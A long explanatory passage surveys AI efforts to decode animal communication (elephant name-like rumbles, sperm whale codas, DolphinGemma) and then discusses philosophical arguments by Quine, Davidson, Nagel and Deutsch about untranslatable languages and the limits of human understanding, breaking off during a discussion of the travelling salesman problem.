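With African elephants, researchers have also tested whether the information a program finds in a call matters to the animals. Elephants keep in touch using low calls known as rumbles. In *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024) investigated whether rumbles contain something like a name. They gathered 469 rumbles from 101 callers to 117 receivers in Kenya. They used a call only if an observer could tell whom it was for, such as a calf the caller was comforting or the one adult who had wandered away from the family.

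The researchers trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to identify the receiver from the sound. It was right for 27.5% of the calls, compared with 8% when the acoustic measurements were scrambled. The program might have done this by recognising the caller's voice and guessing one of her usual companions, so the researchers also compared rumbles from the same caller. Her calls to one elephant were more alike than her calls to different elephants, even when those elephants had the same relationship to her.

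Next, they played rumbles to 17 wild elephants from a loudspeaker about 50 metres away. Almost all the elephants heard two calls from the same female, played at least a week apart. She had originally addressed one to the elephant being tested and the other to another elephant. An elephant that responded only because it liked or feared the caller should have responded equally to both.

The elephants approached the speaker sooner after hearing a call meant for them than after one meant for another elephant. They also answered sooner and about 2.4 times as often. One elephant called eight times and walked towards the speaker after the call meant for it, but called only once and did not approach after the other. Only one elephant clearly responded more to the wrong call. However, the elephants did not become alert significantly sooner or stay alert for longer.

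It is less clear that the labels are names in the human sense, since people generally use the same name for a given person. The program identified the receiver only 1.1% of the time, no better than chance, when its training data included no rumbles from that caller to that receiver. A separate comparison found a slight similarity between different callers' rumbles to the same elephant. Elephants may use partly private nicknames, or there may have been too few calls to detect a shared name. The researchers also could not isolate the part of a rumble that identifies the receiver, so they can replay a recorded "name" but not use it in a new call.

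Older experiments without AI came closer to identifying what a call means. In *Bee Threat Elicits Alarm Call in African Elephants* (2010), King, Soltis and colleagues played the sound of disturbed bees to elephants, which retreated, shook their heads and gave a distinctive rumble. When other elephants heard a recording of the rumble, they also retreated and shook their heads. In *African Elephant Alarm Calls Distinguish between Threats from Humans and Bees* (2014), Soltis, King and colleagues did a similar experiment with the voices of Samburu herdsmen, who compete with elephants for water. Elephants that heard recordings of the resulting alarm calls became watchful or fled. The first rumble might mean "bees!", since shaking the head may help an elephant avoid stings, but "something is about to sting" would fit the same evidence.

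### Continuing a conversation without understanding it

Generative models learn to produce new animal sounds. The best known is *DolphinGemma*, which Google announced in April 2025 with the Wild Dolphin Project. The group has studied Atlantic spotted dolphins in the Bahamas since 1985. The model converts recordings into a sequence of tokens and learns to predict which sounds come next, as a language model does with text. It has about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so it is small enough to run on a phone that researchers can take to sea.

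A model can predict animal calls well without translating them. Suppose it learns that dolphins answer call A with call B nine times out of ten. Call A might mean "where are you?" and call B "over here". They might instead mean "shark" and "this way", or the exchange might be only a greeting. The model would make the same predictions with the same accuracy in every case.

Chatbots also learn by predicting the next token but, unlike a dolphin model, they can translate. One reason is that their training text contains many human languages, often with translations between them. People can also read and correct a chatbot's answers. DolphinGemma takes in dolphin sounds and produces more dolphin sounds. Even if its activations tracked what whistles mean, somebody would still have to work out how to read them.

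Newer models have the same limitation, and researchers mostly judge them by how realistic they sound or how well they capture patterns. *GmSLM* (2025) generates the calls of marmosets, which are small monkeys. One test was whether the model could tell real sequences of calls from artificial ones. *Behavior-Conditioned Animal Vocalization Generation* (2026) generates calls to match a given behaviour, which could eventually let researchers request a particular kind of call, but the study used existing recordings and involved no new experiments with animals. Generated calls are not yet fully realistic either. Sinha and Chavan found measurable differences between real sperm whale codas and those generated by a model called WhAM.

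The Wild Dolphin Project is also trying to build a code that people and dolphins can share. Its underwater computer, CHAT, plays invented whistles that stand for things dolphins like to play with, such as seagrass or a scarf. The researchers hope that dolphins will copy a whistle to ask for the object. *The Relevance of Human Whistled Languages* describes an earlier case in which two young captive dolphins spontaneously imitated computer-made whistles and used them while playing with the matching toys. Even if CHAT works, it won't show what any natural whistle means, because people chose the meanings of the whistles it plays.

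### The Doctor Dolittle challenge

Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University have proposed a standard, the Doctor Dolittle challenge, for deciding when AI has succeeded in translating an animal's communication. To pass, a system must communicate using the animal's own signals, do so in several contexts, and get a response that researchers can measure.

*AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (Yovel and Rechavi, 2023) identifies three obstacles. First, a model can generate a new call, but it is very difficult to establish the call's context, and people will always be biased by their own perception of the world. Second, models are prone to shortcut learning, so if most recordings of fights come from windy days, a model may learn to detect wind instead of fights. Third, animals seem to communicate about a narrow range of matters, such as danger and courtship, so there may be little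 else to talk to them about.

None of the main projects meets all three conditions.

| Project | Animal's own signals? | Several contexts? | Measured response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm whale codas (Sharma and colleagues; Beguš and colleagues) | Analysed but not played to whales | No | No |
| Elephant "names" (Pardo and colleagues) | Yes, as recordings | No, nearly all were long-distance contact calls | Yes |
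| Elephant alarm calls (King and colleagues; Soltis and colleagues) | Yes, as recordings | No, only alarm | Yes |
| DolphinGemma | Imitations | Not tested | None in Google's announcement |
| CHAT | No, invented whistles | Only requests for objects | Intended |

Some of the researchers involved say they are aiming for something else. Google says that CHAT is not meant to decipher natural dolphin communication. Katie Zacarian of the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that develops AI for studying animal communication, told Nautilus that its technology is "an assistive tool", comparable to a microscope or telescope. She does not expect it to lead to a universal translator. Sharma and her colleagues argue against playing codas to whales too soon, because researchers need to understand the structure first to design a fair test, and careless playbacks could do lasting harm to an already vulnerable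 population.

Others are more optimistic. A group led by the biologist Christian Rutz argued in 2023 that decoding animal communication was coming within reach, according to the University of St Andrews' *The code breakers*. Project CETI, the non-profit behind much of the sperm whale research, aims to translate the whales' communication. Beguš said in a Gizmodo article, which SoylentNews reposted in April 2026, that his team hopes to understand and use about 20 sperm whale expressions by 2031, including verbs for diving and sleeping.

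The challenge tests communication better than it tests translation. A hunter with a duck call can get a measurable response from ducks without knowing what the call means to them. A program could likewise learn by trial and error which sounds make elephants approach, retreat or answer, and pass the challenge in several contexts without anyone knowing what the sounds mean. Conversely, a person who could translate every coda but had no loudspeaker to play sounds back would fail. Passing would be strong evidence that a system can use the animal's signals, but people would still need to explain why the signals work.

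### What human languages offer a translator

Translators of even the most difficult human languages can expect people to talk about food, family and the weather, and can usually see what they are talking about. Sperm whales, however, spend about 50 minutes of every hour hunting squid in deep water and about 10 near the surface, so researchers miss most of what the whales might discuss, and can't assume that they discuss it. Even the theory of Goldwasser and her colleagues requires some common ground.

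It is also hard to infer what a call refers to from when it occurs. Baisas (2026) gives an example in *Sperm whales change how they communicate when ships are nearby*, and the article's summary includes a joke that the whales may be talking about the people sailing past. They may be, but people also change how they talk in a noisy bar, usually without talking about the noise. Elephants are more promising because researchers can recognise each animal by its ears, so they know who a "name" would refer to. Names might provide a starting point, as they did with Linear B.

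Perhaps the biggest obstacle is the lack of a speaker who can correct mistakes. A linguist learning an unwritten language can point to a second animal, ask whether it is also a "vin", and be told no. She can ask hundreds of such questions in a day. The closest substitute is playing recorded calls to animals, which is much slower. Pardo and his colleagues waited an average of about 30 days before playing another call to the same elephant, so that the earlier call would not influence its next response.

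This makes "dive" a sensible early target for translation. The tags that record codas also record depth, so if researchers ever identify a coda that seems to mean "dive", they can play it and see whether the whales go down. A coda about something that happened yesterday would be much harder to check.

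## Could there be a language that no translation reaches?

Nobody has translated sperm whale codas, but that doesn't show they are untranslatable. Nobody can read Linear A either, and it almost certainly records an ordinary human language. Two American philosophers considered what a translator could achieve with unlimited time and cooperative speakers. W. V. O. Quine argued that she would face too many translations that all fit everything the speakers do. Donald Davidson argued that she could never find a language with no translation at all.

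### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist translating a language unrelated to any she knows, without an interpreter or a dictionary. He called this radical translation. When a rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai". She guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "gavagai?" in various situations. If people agree whenever they can see a rabbit and disagree otherwise, she can translate the whole utterance as something like "Look, a rabbit!"

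She still doesn't know whether the word refers to rabbits, to parts of a living rabbit, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, and pointing to one means pointing to all of them. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only if she knows the word for "same". Suppose she thinks it is "plin". The table shows how people would answer "Is this gavagai plin that gavagai?" on two readings of the words.

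| She points to | "Gavagai" means "rabbit" and "plin" means "the same as" | "Gavagai" means "rabbit part" and "plin" means "from the same animal as" |
|---|---|---|
| One rabbit's ear, then its foot | Yes | Yes |
| The ears of two different rabbits | No | No |

The answers are identical, so she can't use them to decide which reading is right. If she asks a cleverer question, she can still keep either reading by adjusting the meaning of some other word. According to *Quine, Willard van Orman*, an encyclopedia entry, Quine called these word-by-word matches analytical hypotheses. He claimed that many complete sets of them would fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet give incompatible translations of countless sentences.

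The rabbit example understates Quine's claim, because "there's a rabbit" and "there are some rabbit parts" are true in the same situations. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), quoted in EncycloSearch, he wrote that the serious thesis concerns whole sentences. Two translations might disagree about what a sentence asserts, and differences in how other sentences are translated would compensate. The reversed row of words in the toy example worked like this, but a single captioned picture would settle that case. Quine thought that even every possible observation would not settle the translation of sentences far removed from anything visible, such as those about neutrinos. He never produced two complete rival translations of a real language, so this stronger claim depends on his general argument.

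*Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) identifies the argument's premise as the view that observable behaviour is the only evidence available to anyone who uses or hears a language. If meaning consists of nothing beyond that behaviour, and the behaviour fits several translations, nothing makes one of them correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes this conclusion as sceptical, because there is no fact for the linguist to discover. Translation would still be useful, since the linguist could buy a rabbit for dinner with either reading of "gavagai".

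### Do simplicity and shared psychology settle the meaning?

The obvious objection is that "rabbit" is simpler than "rabbit part". A dictionary built on rabbit parts would need convoluted entries for "same" and every number word, because one rabbit has many parts. Quine agreed that any sensible linguist would choose the simpler dictionary, but he considered this a matter of convenience. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that physicists also have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about physics. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because both translations would still fit even if physicists settled every physical fact about the speakers and their surroundings. That reply will convince only people who already accept that facts about meaning would have to show up among the physical facts.

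Shared psychology gives a better reason to prefer "rabbit". Philopedia's *Gavagai Problem* notes that human perception naturally divides the world into objects, and that speakers tend to talk about what stands out to both of them. People also evolved to keep track of predators and prey. The linguist therefore knows what kind of creature she is dealing with before anyone speaks. A strict follower of Quine could still answer that this only explains which translation comes naturally to people. But a speaker who meant "rabbit part" would need a mind unlike any known human mind.

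This reply is much weaker when the speaker is a sperm whale. Suppose a whale produces a particular coda whenever it detects a squid by echo in dark water. The coda might refer to the squid, the echo, or the place to dive. Knowing what stands out to people doesn't help much, since people don't hunt this way. The evolutionary point helps slightly more, because a whale that couldn't keep track of squid would starve.

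Simplicity is only a weak guide to choosing between translations. A researcher can still prefer the shorter dictionary, but she measures its length in English words. "Squid" is one word and "the kind of echo that a squid returns" is eight, which reflects what English speakers talk about. Whales might have one word for that echo and need several to say "squid."

Experiments can narrow the options further. In principle, researchers could play a squid's echo where there is no squid. They could also play the sound of wasps to elephants to find out whether the "bee" rumble means "bees!" or "something is about to sting". These ambiguities are ordinary gaps in the evidence. Only those that would remain after every possible test are indeterminate in Quine's sense, and they make no difference to anyone who just wants to predict what the animals will do. (Researchers face a related problem when incompatible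 descriptions fit the same activation in an AI model.)

### Davidson's argument

Quine assumed that his linguist was dealing with a language. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, asked whether something could be a language if it could not be translated at all. He was arguing against conceptual relativism, the idea that some groups have such different concepts that what counts as real for one may not for another. He noticed that people who defend this idea explain their examples in ordinary English. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, claimed that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", but used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant.

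Davidson distinguished total failure of translation, in which nobody could translate any significant range of sentences, from partial failure, in which people could translate some sentences but not others. His case against total failure combines several parts of the paper:

1. An interpreter can't work out what a speaker's sentences mean without knowing a good deal about what he believes.
2. She can't work out his beliefs in any detail without understanding his sentences.
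3. To escape this circle, she has to start from evidence that assumes neither, such as which sentences he accepts as true and when.
4. To get from that evidence to meanings, she has to assume that he is right about most things by her own standards. She then matches each sentence with circumstances that hold when he accepts it.
5. A successful interpretation therefore requires broad agreement, and she can recognise a mistake or an odd belief only against that background.
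6. If no interpretation of this kind works for any significant part of a creature's behaviour, she has no grounds for treating that behaviour as speech.
7. Nothing could therefore count as evidence of a language wholly beyond translation.

Philosophers call the assumption that a speaker is mostly right the principle of charity. The name is slightly misleading, because Davidson thinks we can't understand anyone without making this assumption. In his example, a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in the position of the rear one. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely to be using the word "yawl" differently than to be mistaken about the mast.

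In their theory, Goldwasser and her colleagues apply something very like the principle of charity to whales. They prefer the most plausible translations, which amounts to assuming that whales mostly say things people would find sensible.

Davidson also considered whether somebody else could confirm that an untranslatable language exists. Suppose people can translate Saturnian into English, and a Saturnian reports that he can translate Plutonian, which nobody can translate into English. People would understand this report only through their translation of Saturnian. Davidson suggests that they would then wonder whether that translation was correct.

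### Impossible, or only impossible to recognise?

The argument so far concerns evidence, but things can exist without leaving any. It either rained on a given spot on a given day a million years ago or it didn't, even if nobody could ever find out. Gäb (2018) applies this view to language in *Realismus und unübersetzbare Sprachen*, arguing that untranslatable languages are possible but that nobody could recognise one.

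To rule out an untranslatable language, Davidson needs to show that the idea of an unrecognisable language makes no sense. A system of signs might count as a language if it organises the world or fits the facts, whether or not anyone can translate it. Davidson replies that organising a closet means arranging the things in it. Likewise, a language that organised the world would have to distinguish the things in it, and translators could use those distinctions. He thinks "fits the facts" just means "true", so an untranslatable language would be a set of sentences that are largely true but have no translation.

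Davidson doubts that anyone understands truth, as applied to language, independently of translation. He relies on a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski set for theories of truth. For every sentence in a language, a satisfactory theory must imply a statement like this one:

"La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half translates the French sentence into English. If a sentence has no English translation, an English speaker can't fill in that half.

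This is probably the weakest part of Davidson's argument. It shows that English speakers couldn't say in English what would make such a sentence true, but the speakers of the other language could still say it in theirs. The conclusion about evidence is more secure, but if every attempt to translate codas fails, it won't help whale researchers determine why. The codas may not be a language at all, or the researchers may have too few recordings.

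### How much failure remains possible?

Davidson accepted that translation can fail locally, since one language may contain simple predicates (terms such as "is red") that no predicate in another language matches. People can recognise such a gap because the rest of the translation works. But he denied that such a gap proves the speakers have a different conceptual scheme. If an eighteenth-century sailor said that whales were fish, he might have had a false belief about whales or a wider concept of fish. Davidson argued that no evidence could force an interpreter to choose one explanation over the other.

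If the argument is sound, it rules out a language that people could not translate any significant part of. It sets no clear limit on how much of a language they might be unable to translate, as long as they can translate enough to recognise it as a language.

*Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski, 2006) discusses the philosopher Timothy Williamson's extreme case of partial translation failure. In it, Martians are as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above cats. They speak English, and they tell people that only the duller expressions in their own language have English equivalents. Because the Martians say this in English, people have much better reason to trust it than the report about Plutonian.

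Mantykoski replies that the Martians could add their words to English. "Hausdorff space", a term from mathematics, is part of English even though many English speakers will never understand it. But some English speakers do understand it, and they can explain it and correct people who misuse it. If no human could ever understand a Martian word, adding it to English would give people a new sound without its meaning.

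Alternatively, Mantykoski suggests that the Martians may have a "superlanguage" that does not express truths and is therefore not a language. This protects Davidson's conclusion by narrowing what counts as a language. Davidson himself said it would be unsatisfactory just to decree that a language must be translatable.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a simpler reason to expect limits. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reconstructs his argument. Some people have a permanent mental age of nine and will never conceive of some things that other adults can. Beings might exist whose minds exceed an ordinary adult's by a similar margin, and they might conceive of things that no ordinary adult could. If everyone had a permanent mental age of nine, a philosopher among them who argued that nothing lay beyond their concepts would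 be wrong. It is hard to see why ordinary adults are better placed to claim this.

Nagel attributed to Davidson the view that whatever exists must be something humans could conceive of, and called this a form of idealism. In *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, Edward disputes the label. A person can hold this view and still accept that mountains and rivers would continue to exist if every mind disappeared.

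The nine-year-olds share thousands of words with other adults, so translation between the two groups mostly works. Their case therefore doesn't threaten Davidson's argument against total failure of translation. It does challenge a stronger claim that Edward finds in Davidson's remarks on truth, which is that people can translate every true sentence of any other language into their own.

Edward argues that Davidson could accept that some truths are beyond human understanding and still deny that they are beyond translation. Imagine that a child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign. The players explain, using only words the child knows, that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate it on the board. The child can follow simpler cases but will never be able to follow this one. Similarly, English might be able to express everything a superior being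 knows, but in sentences that no human could understand.

This works well for explanations that are too long or intricate to follow, but less well when the listener lacks a concept. A child who has never grasped what an imaginary number is can learn it from familiar words only if some arrangement of those words would teach it. The disagreement is over whether old concepts are always enough to teach new ones. Nagel's example gives us reason to suspect that there are concepts humans can't learn, but an analogy can't show that there are any.

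### Can every language express every thought?

The philosopher Jerrold Katz proposed in the 1970s that every natural language can express every thought in some sentence, which philosophers call the principle of effability. It is plausible because speakers can borrow words, coin new ones, or replace a missing word with a long description. The principle differs from the physicist David Deutsch's claim that humans can understand anything explicable, since a sentence can express a thought that its readers don't understand.

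The difficulty with Katz's principle is deciding how much speakers may add to a language. If a language has no number words above "two", its speakers can't say that seventeen is a prime number until they learn to count and have words for the numbers. The principle looks false if such additions aren't allowed, and if they are, it is mostly a claim about what people can learn.

Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, shows that people can express a fact without knowing what it is. Suppose Alice is thinking about exactly one fact. Other people can stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence whose content is that fact. They can then use the sentence to express the fact, much as they could repeat a Martian word without understanding it. Pruss adds that this might not work for every fact. If people could think about a particular fact only while also thinking about two others, they might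 have no way to single it out.

There could also be facts that no human can represent in thought or language. In *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis, part 2* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Hofweber suggests that reality might contain far more than people can represent, and that the rest might be completely hidden from them. He compares people to integers (whole numbers) who believe that only integers exist. Adding, subtracting or multiplying integers always gives another integer, so an integer limited to these operations would never come across a half. Similarly, people who combine facts they can represent may only ever reach other facts they can represent.

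Hofweber calls this the sub-algebra hypothesis. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2018), he concludes that it supports humility in metaphysics, the study of what reality as a whole is like, but not in ordinary inquiry. A biologist, for example, would lose nothing by ignoring facts that never affect her work.

The comparison also suggests how a limit might show up in science. One and two are integers, but dividing one by two gives a number that is not. Similarly, explaining a familiar fact might require concepts that people could never have, in which case they would know the fact but never find the explanation. McGinn believes consciousness is such a case. The sub-algebra hypothesis is therefore reassuring only if explanations of familiar facts never involve facts that people cannot represent.

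### Wittgenstein's lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this, he describes visitors to a country with entirely strange traditions, who may master the language and still not understand the people. So he seems to mean that we could translate the lion's words and still not understand the lion, though out of context the line sounds like a claim that its language would be untranslatable. Someone might correctly translate a lion's remark as "the grass is wrong today" and not know why it mattered, how to reply sensibly, or what the lion would do next.

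The philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed. He thought people would understand a talking lion perfectly well but learn little about ordinary lions from it, because a lion that could talk would have a very different mind. Davidson's argument also gives some reason for optimism, since an interpreter could identify the lion's words as language only by finding that she and the lion agreed about a good deal. They might agree about water, heat and antelopes but not about whatever is wrong with the grass.

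Whale researchers could end up in the same position. Goldwasser and her colleagues imagined a mermaid who translates whale codas into English. Even if she translated every coda correctly, her readers would learn little from lines such as "(something about echolocation)". They would need someone to explain what the whales were doing with the echoes and why it was worth mentioning.

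## Can everything that is explicable be explained to humans?

Davidson argued that nobody could find a language wholly beyond translation, but people may still fail to understand the translation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch claims that humans can understand anything that has an explanation, a view known as explanatory universality. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects instead that parts of reality are as far beyond humans as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees.

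### Rees's chimpanzee and Deutsch's answer

Rees (2010), in *In the beginning*, finds it remarkable that people with much the same brains as their ancestors on the African savannah understand anything about atoms or galaxies. He suggests that other things may be beyond human understanding, just as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee. He expects people to reach a limit first with very complex systems, above all their own brains.

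Deutsch quotes another version of this comparison in his book, in a passage that the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces. His reply runs roughly as follows:

1. A human brain can carry out any computation that any other physical system can, given enough time and memory.
2. People can add speed and memory by using pencil and paper, or computers.
3. Nothing is therefore closed to people merely because it takes more speed or memory than a brain has.
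4. If part of reality is still closed to them, it must be because some other mind has a different kind of ability, which no amount of computing power could replace.
5. To claim that such a part exists is to claim that the world is not explicable, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.
6. No explicable part of reality is therefore closed to humans.

Deutsch illustrates the point about tools with a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." On the supernatural, he argues that anyone willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans could explain might as well have kept believing in the Greek myths.

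Deutsch guesses that every real AI would be a person, meaning a general-purpose explainer like a human. In *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, he told the physicist Sean Carroll that such an AI might think many times faster than people but could not, in principle, understand more. If he is right, people could eventually learn any explanation it found.

He does not think that progress with today's systems brings such a machine closer. One point in the summary of his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* is that progress in AI is not progress in artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities). His argument therefore offers little reassurance about a program like EchoNext, which can be right about a patient's heart even when no human or machine has an explanation to give.

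### What a universal computer can do

The first step of the argument relies on a discovery Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing imagined a simple machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a paper tape, following a fixed table of rules. One table might make the machine add numbers, and another might make it sort them. He proved that a single machine can do the work of any other if the other machine's table is written on its tape. This is why a phone can serve as a calculator, a map or a chess opponent without any change to its parts.

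Computer scientists call such a machine universal, or Turing-complete. Turing also conjectured that no machine could compute anything his could not, and Deutsch says he has proved this on the assumption that quantum theory is true. A person with a pencil, enough paper and a copy of the rules can compute whatever a universal machine can, but much more slowly.

Some cognitive scientists think that human concepts have a similar reach. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) respond to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept. Fodor thought that people learn by testing hypotheses, and that they can test only hypotheses they can already express. Rule and Piantadosi reply that humans probably have no expressive power left to gain, because they can build new concepts by combining the ones they have. For instance, someone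 with the concepts "cause", "go" and "up" can construct "lift", meaning to cause something to go up. But Rule and Piantadosi add that limited resources severely restrict human thought in practice.

Universality does not make every question answerable. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Deutsch accepts such limits but denies that they prevent understanding. In the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that if a law of physics contained a function nobody could compute, physicists could write it as f(x) and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions but could still understand the law.

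Nor does universality supply the program. A phone can run any chess program, but somebody has to write one first.

### Following rules without understanding them

Suppose a teacher gives a child two marks, each 0 or 1, and two rules. The child must write 1 in the left box if both marks are 1, and 1 in the right box if exactly one mark is 1. Any box that doesn't get a 1 gets a 0.

| First mark | Second mark | Left box | Right box |
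|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The child has just added two numbers in binary, the notation computers use, in which 10 means two. She can get every answer right without knowing this. The right-hand box also describes a staircase light that has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up, and she can't tell from the rules which subject she is working on.

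With enough rules like these, she could execute any program. She could calculate EchoNext's risk score for a patient without knowing that people have hearts. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, which would take her about 4,400 years at one operation a second. But extra time would not help her understand the result. A contributor to the forum thread makes a similar point about his kindergarten self, who could have learned to carry out any logical operation but would have had no idea why he was doing it.

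Rees draws the same distinction in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014), whose title states the idea he wants scientists to retire. He writes that "being computable isn't the same as being conceptually graspable". His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape defined by a very short rule. Whether a number c is in the set depends on what happens when you start from zero and repeatedly square the current value and add c. If c is 1, the values are 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on, growing without limit, so 1 is outside the set. If c is −1, the values alternate between 0 and −1 forever, so −1 is inside. Nobody could picture the shape from this rule, though a computer draws it easily.

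The example is less damaging to Deutsch than it looks, because it concerns the ability to picture something, as with the tesseract. Once a computer has drawn the shape, people can look at it and ask why it has the features it does. Rees gives a better example in *What are the limits of human understanding*, where he imagines a computer that calculates the properties of millions of materials and finds one that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature. Engineers could make the material and confirm that it works, but they might have no idea why that recipe succeeded when the others failed.

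### Deutsch's second kind of universality

Deutsch agrees that executing a program is not understanding. In his earlier book *The Fabric of Reality*, he writes that people cannot understand facts just by memorising them or summarising them in a formula, and that they need an explanation. For example, general relativity predicts the motions of the planets slightly better than Newton's theory does, but Deutsch thinks the important part is its explanation of gravity as the curvature of space and time, and that the predictions are merely consequences of this.

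He thinks that a person understands something by creating an explanation of it, and that creating is the opposite of obeying. He told Carroll that a universal computer has to obey its program perfectly. So the child with her two boxes is behaving like a computer and not yet like an explainer.

The computing argument therefore cannot establish Deutsch's conclusion on its own. He acknowledges this when he distinguishes the computational universality of the brain's hardware, which is fairly uncontroversial, from the explanatory universality of the software it runs. He admits that explanatory universality is "very controversial", though he considers the case for it just as compelling.

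Deutsch bases his case on what he calls the principle of optimism, which is that anything the laws of physics do not forbid is possible with enough knowledge. Suppose the known laws permitted people to achieve something, but no program that a human brain could run would ever achieve it. Scientists could test for that failure as they test for anything else, and it would show that the thing was impossible and the known laws were incomplete. Deutsch concludes that people must be able to achieve anything the true laws permit.

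But this shows at most that some program would give a human brain the understanding it lacks. It doesn't show that people could find that program, or learn it, with the minds they have. Deutsch's own remarks about apes illustrate the gap. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could make the intricate changes to its neurons. He told Carroll that humans differ from great apes by only "a few K of code", or a few thousand bytes. On this account, an ape's hardware is good enough for quantum theory, but the ape will never understand it because it lacks the right program and no teacher can supply it. Rees could reply that humans may also lack a few thousand bytes of code that they would need to understand some things.

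Deutsch answers that there is nothing further to miss, because a mind either has explanatory universality or lacks it. Turing's mathematics supports that kind of claim for computers, but there is no comparable proof for explanation. When Carroll asked for a definition as rigorous as Turing's, Deutsch said none could exist, since people can always invent new kinds of explanation. That may well be true, but without such a definition nobody can prove that humans have crossed the last threshold. In the book he is more cautious and says only that he knows of no plausible argument for separate levels.

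The charge of supernaturalism is weaker. Ordinary limits of a chimpanzee's brain prevent it from understanding quantum theory, and equally ordinary limits of human brains might prevent people from understanding something else. A world that only cleverer minds could explain would still be explicable, unless "explicable" means "explicable to humans", which is the point in dispute.

Deutsch is more convincing when he says that a claim of impossibility needs an explanation. Without one, he told Patel, anyone could call any problem insoluble. Mathematicians who call a question undecidable can prove it, but Rees has only the general observation that brains evolved for other purposes, which would have applied equally to quantum theory before anyone discovered it. Deutsch's argument is a good reason to keep working on a problem that looks hopeless, but it isn't evidence that the work will succeed.

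### Adding to the brain

Computational universality still supports Deutsch's view if a device can be implanted in the brain. Suppose an alien understands something because of a special part of its brain. Deutsch argues that this part can only be a kind of computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device could compute the same signals, so surgeons with enough knowledge could implant one to give a person the same ability. He makes the same argument about someone born without the part of the brain needed for love.

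If understanding is a physical process that a computer can reproduce, this seems right. But it makes the claim about humans less interesting, because an ape could become an explainer in the same way. Deutsch says installing a human mind in an ape would create a person inside deficient hardware, so it is doubtful that the original ape would have learned anything. The same doubt might apply to a person rebuilt to think like an alien.

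One critic in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that if a person and a pencil together produce a result, any understanding may belong to the pair and not to the person. The critic compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Einstein's use of a pencil was different because he took the important results back into his own thinking and could reason further with them. Whether the user can do this is a reasonable test for any tool. A computer has helped a scientist understand the climate, rather than just given her answers, if she can afterwards say what would change with more cloud and why, without running it again.

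### Why do some people understand so much more than others?

Patel raised a more concrete objection with Deutsch. If humans can understand anything explicable, presumably every healthy adult can understand quantum computing, Deutsch's field. But by Patel's account, 21% to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, and could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. It is hard to believe that they could all master quantum computing.

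Deutsch replied that they could, apart from people with brain damage or similar defects. He said that such a large share of the population cannot have these defects, so the difference must lie in what they know and what they want to learn. He gave the example of a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Nothing in the man's brain prevents him, and if he had to move to China he would probably manage. Several of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone who grew up thinking in terms of pride and fear instead of logic would have to learn much more than a language to understand quantum computers, but Deutsch considers this the same kind of task.

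Patel then cited studies of identical twins who grew up in different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match), which he said is about as high as when the same person takes the test on two different days. This suggests that inherited differences matter a great deal. Deutsch replied that some unknown factor might explain the result, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. Twins look alike, so if adults unconsciously respond to some aspect of a child's appearance, separated twins might receive similar treatment.

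This explanation is possible, but weak by Deutsch's own standards. He rejects claims of impossibility because people could make them about anything. Similarly, an unidentified cause that parents respond to without noticing could explain away almost any study of twins. Patel's explanation, that some people inherit greater mental ability, is simpler.

Even so, inherited differences do not refute explanatory universality. A correlation between people's scores does not show a limit on what any of them could learn with better teaching or more time. Deutsch also allows that people may differ in speed and memory, but those differences matter to anyone with limited time to learn. If a good student needs eight years to understand quantum computing, someone who learns at a tenth of her speed would need eighty years.

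### When there is not enough time

Computer scientists distinguish between tasks that a machine can do in principle and tasks that it can finish. In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman wants the shortest route that visits every city once and returns home. For n cities there are

(n − 1)! / 2

possible routes, where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one. With 30 cities, a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about 140 trillion years, or 10,000 times the age of the universe. Faster machines hardly help, since a computer 30 times as fast could deal with only one more city in the same time.

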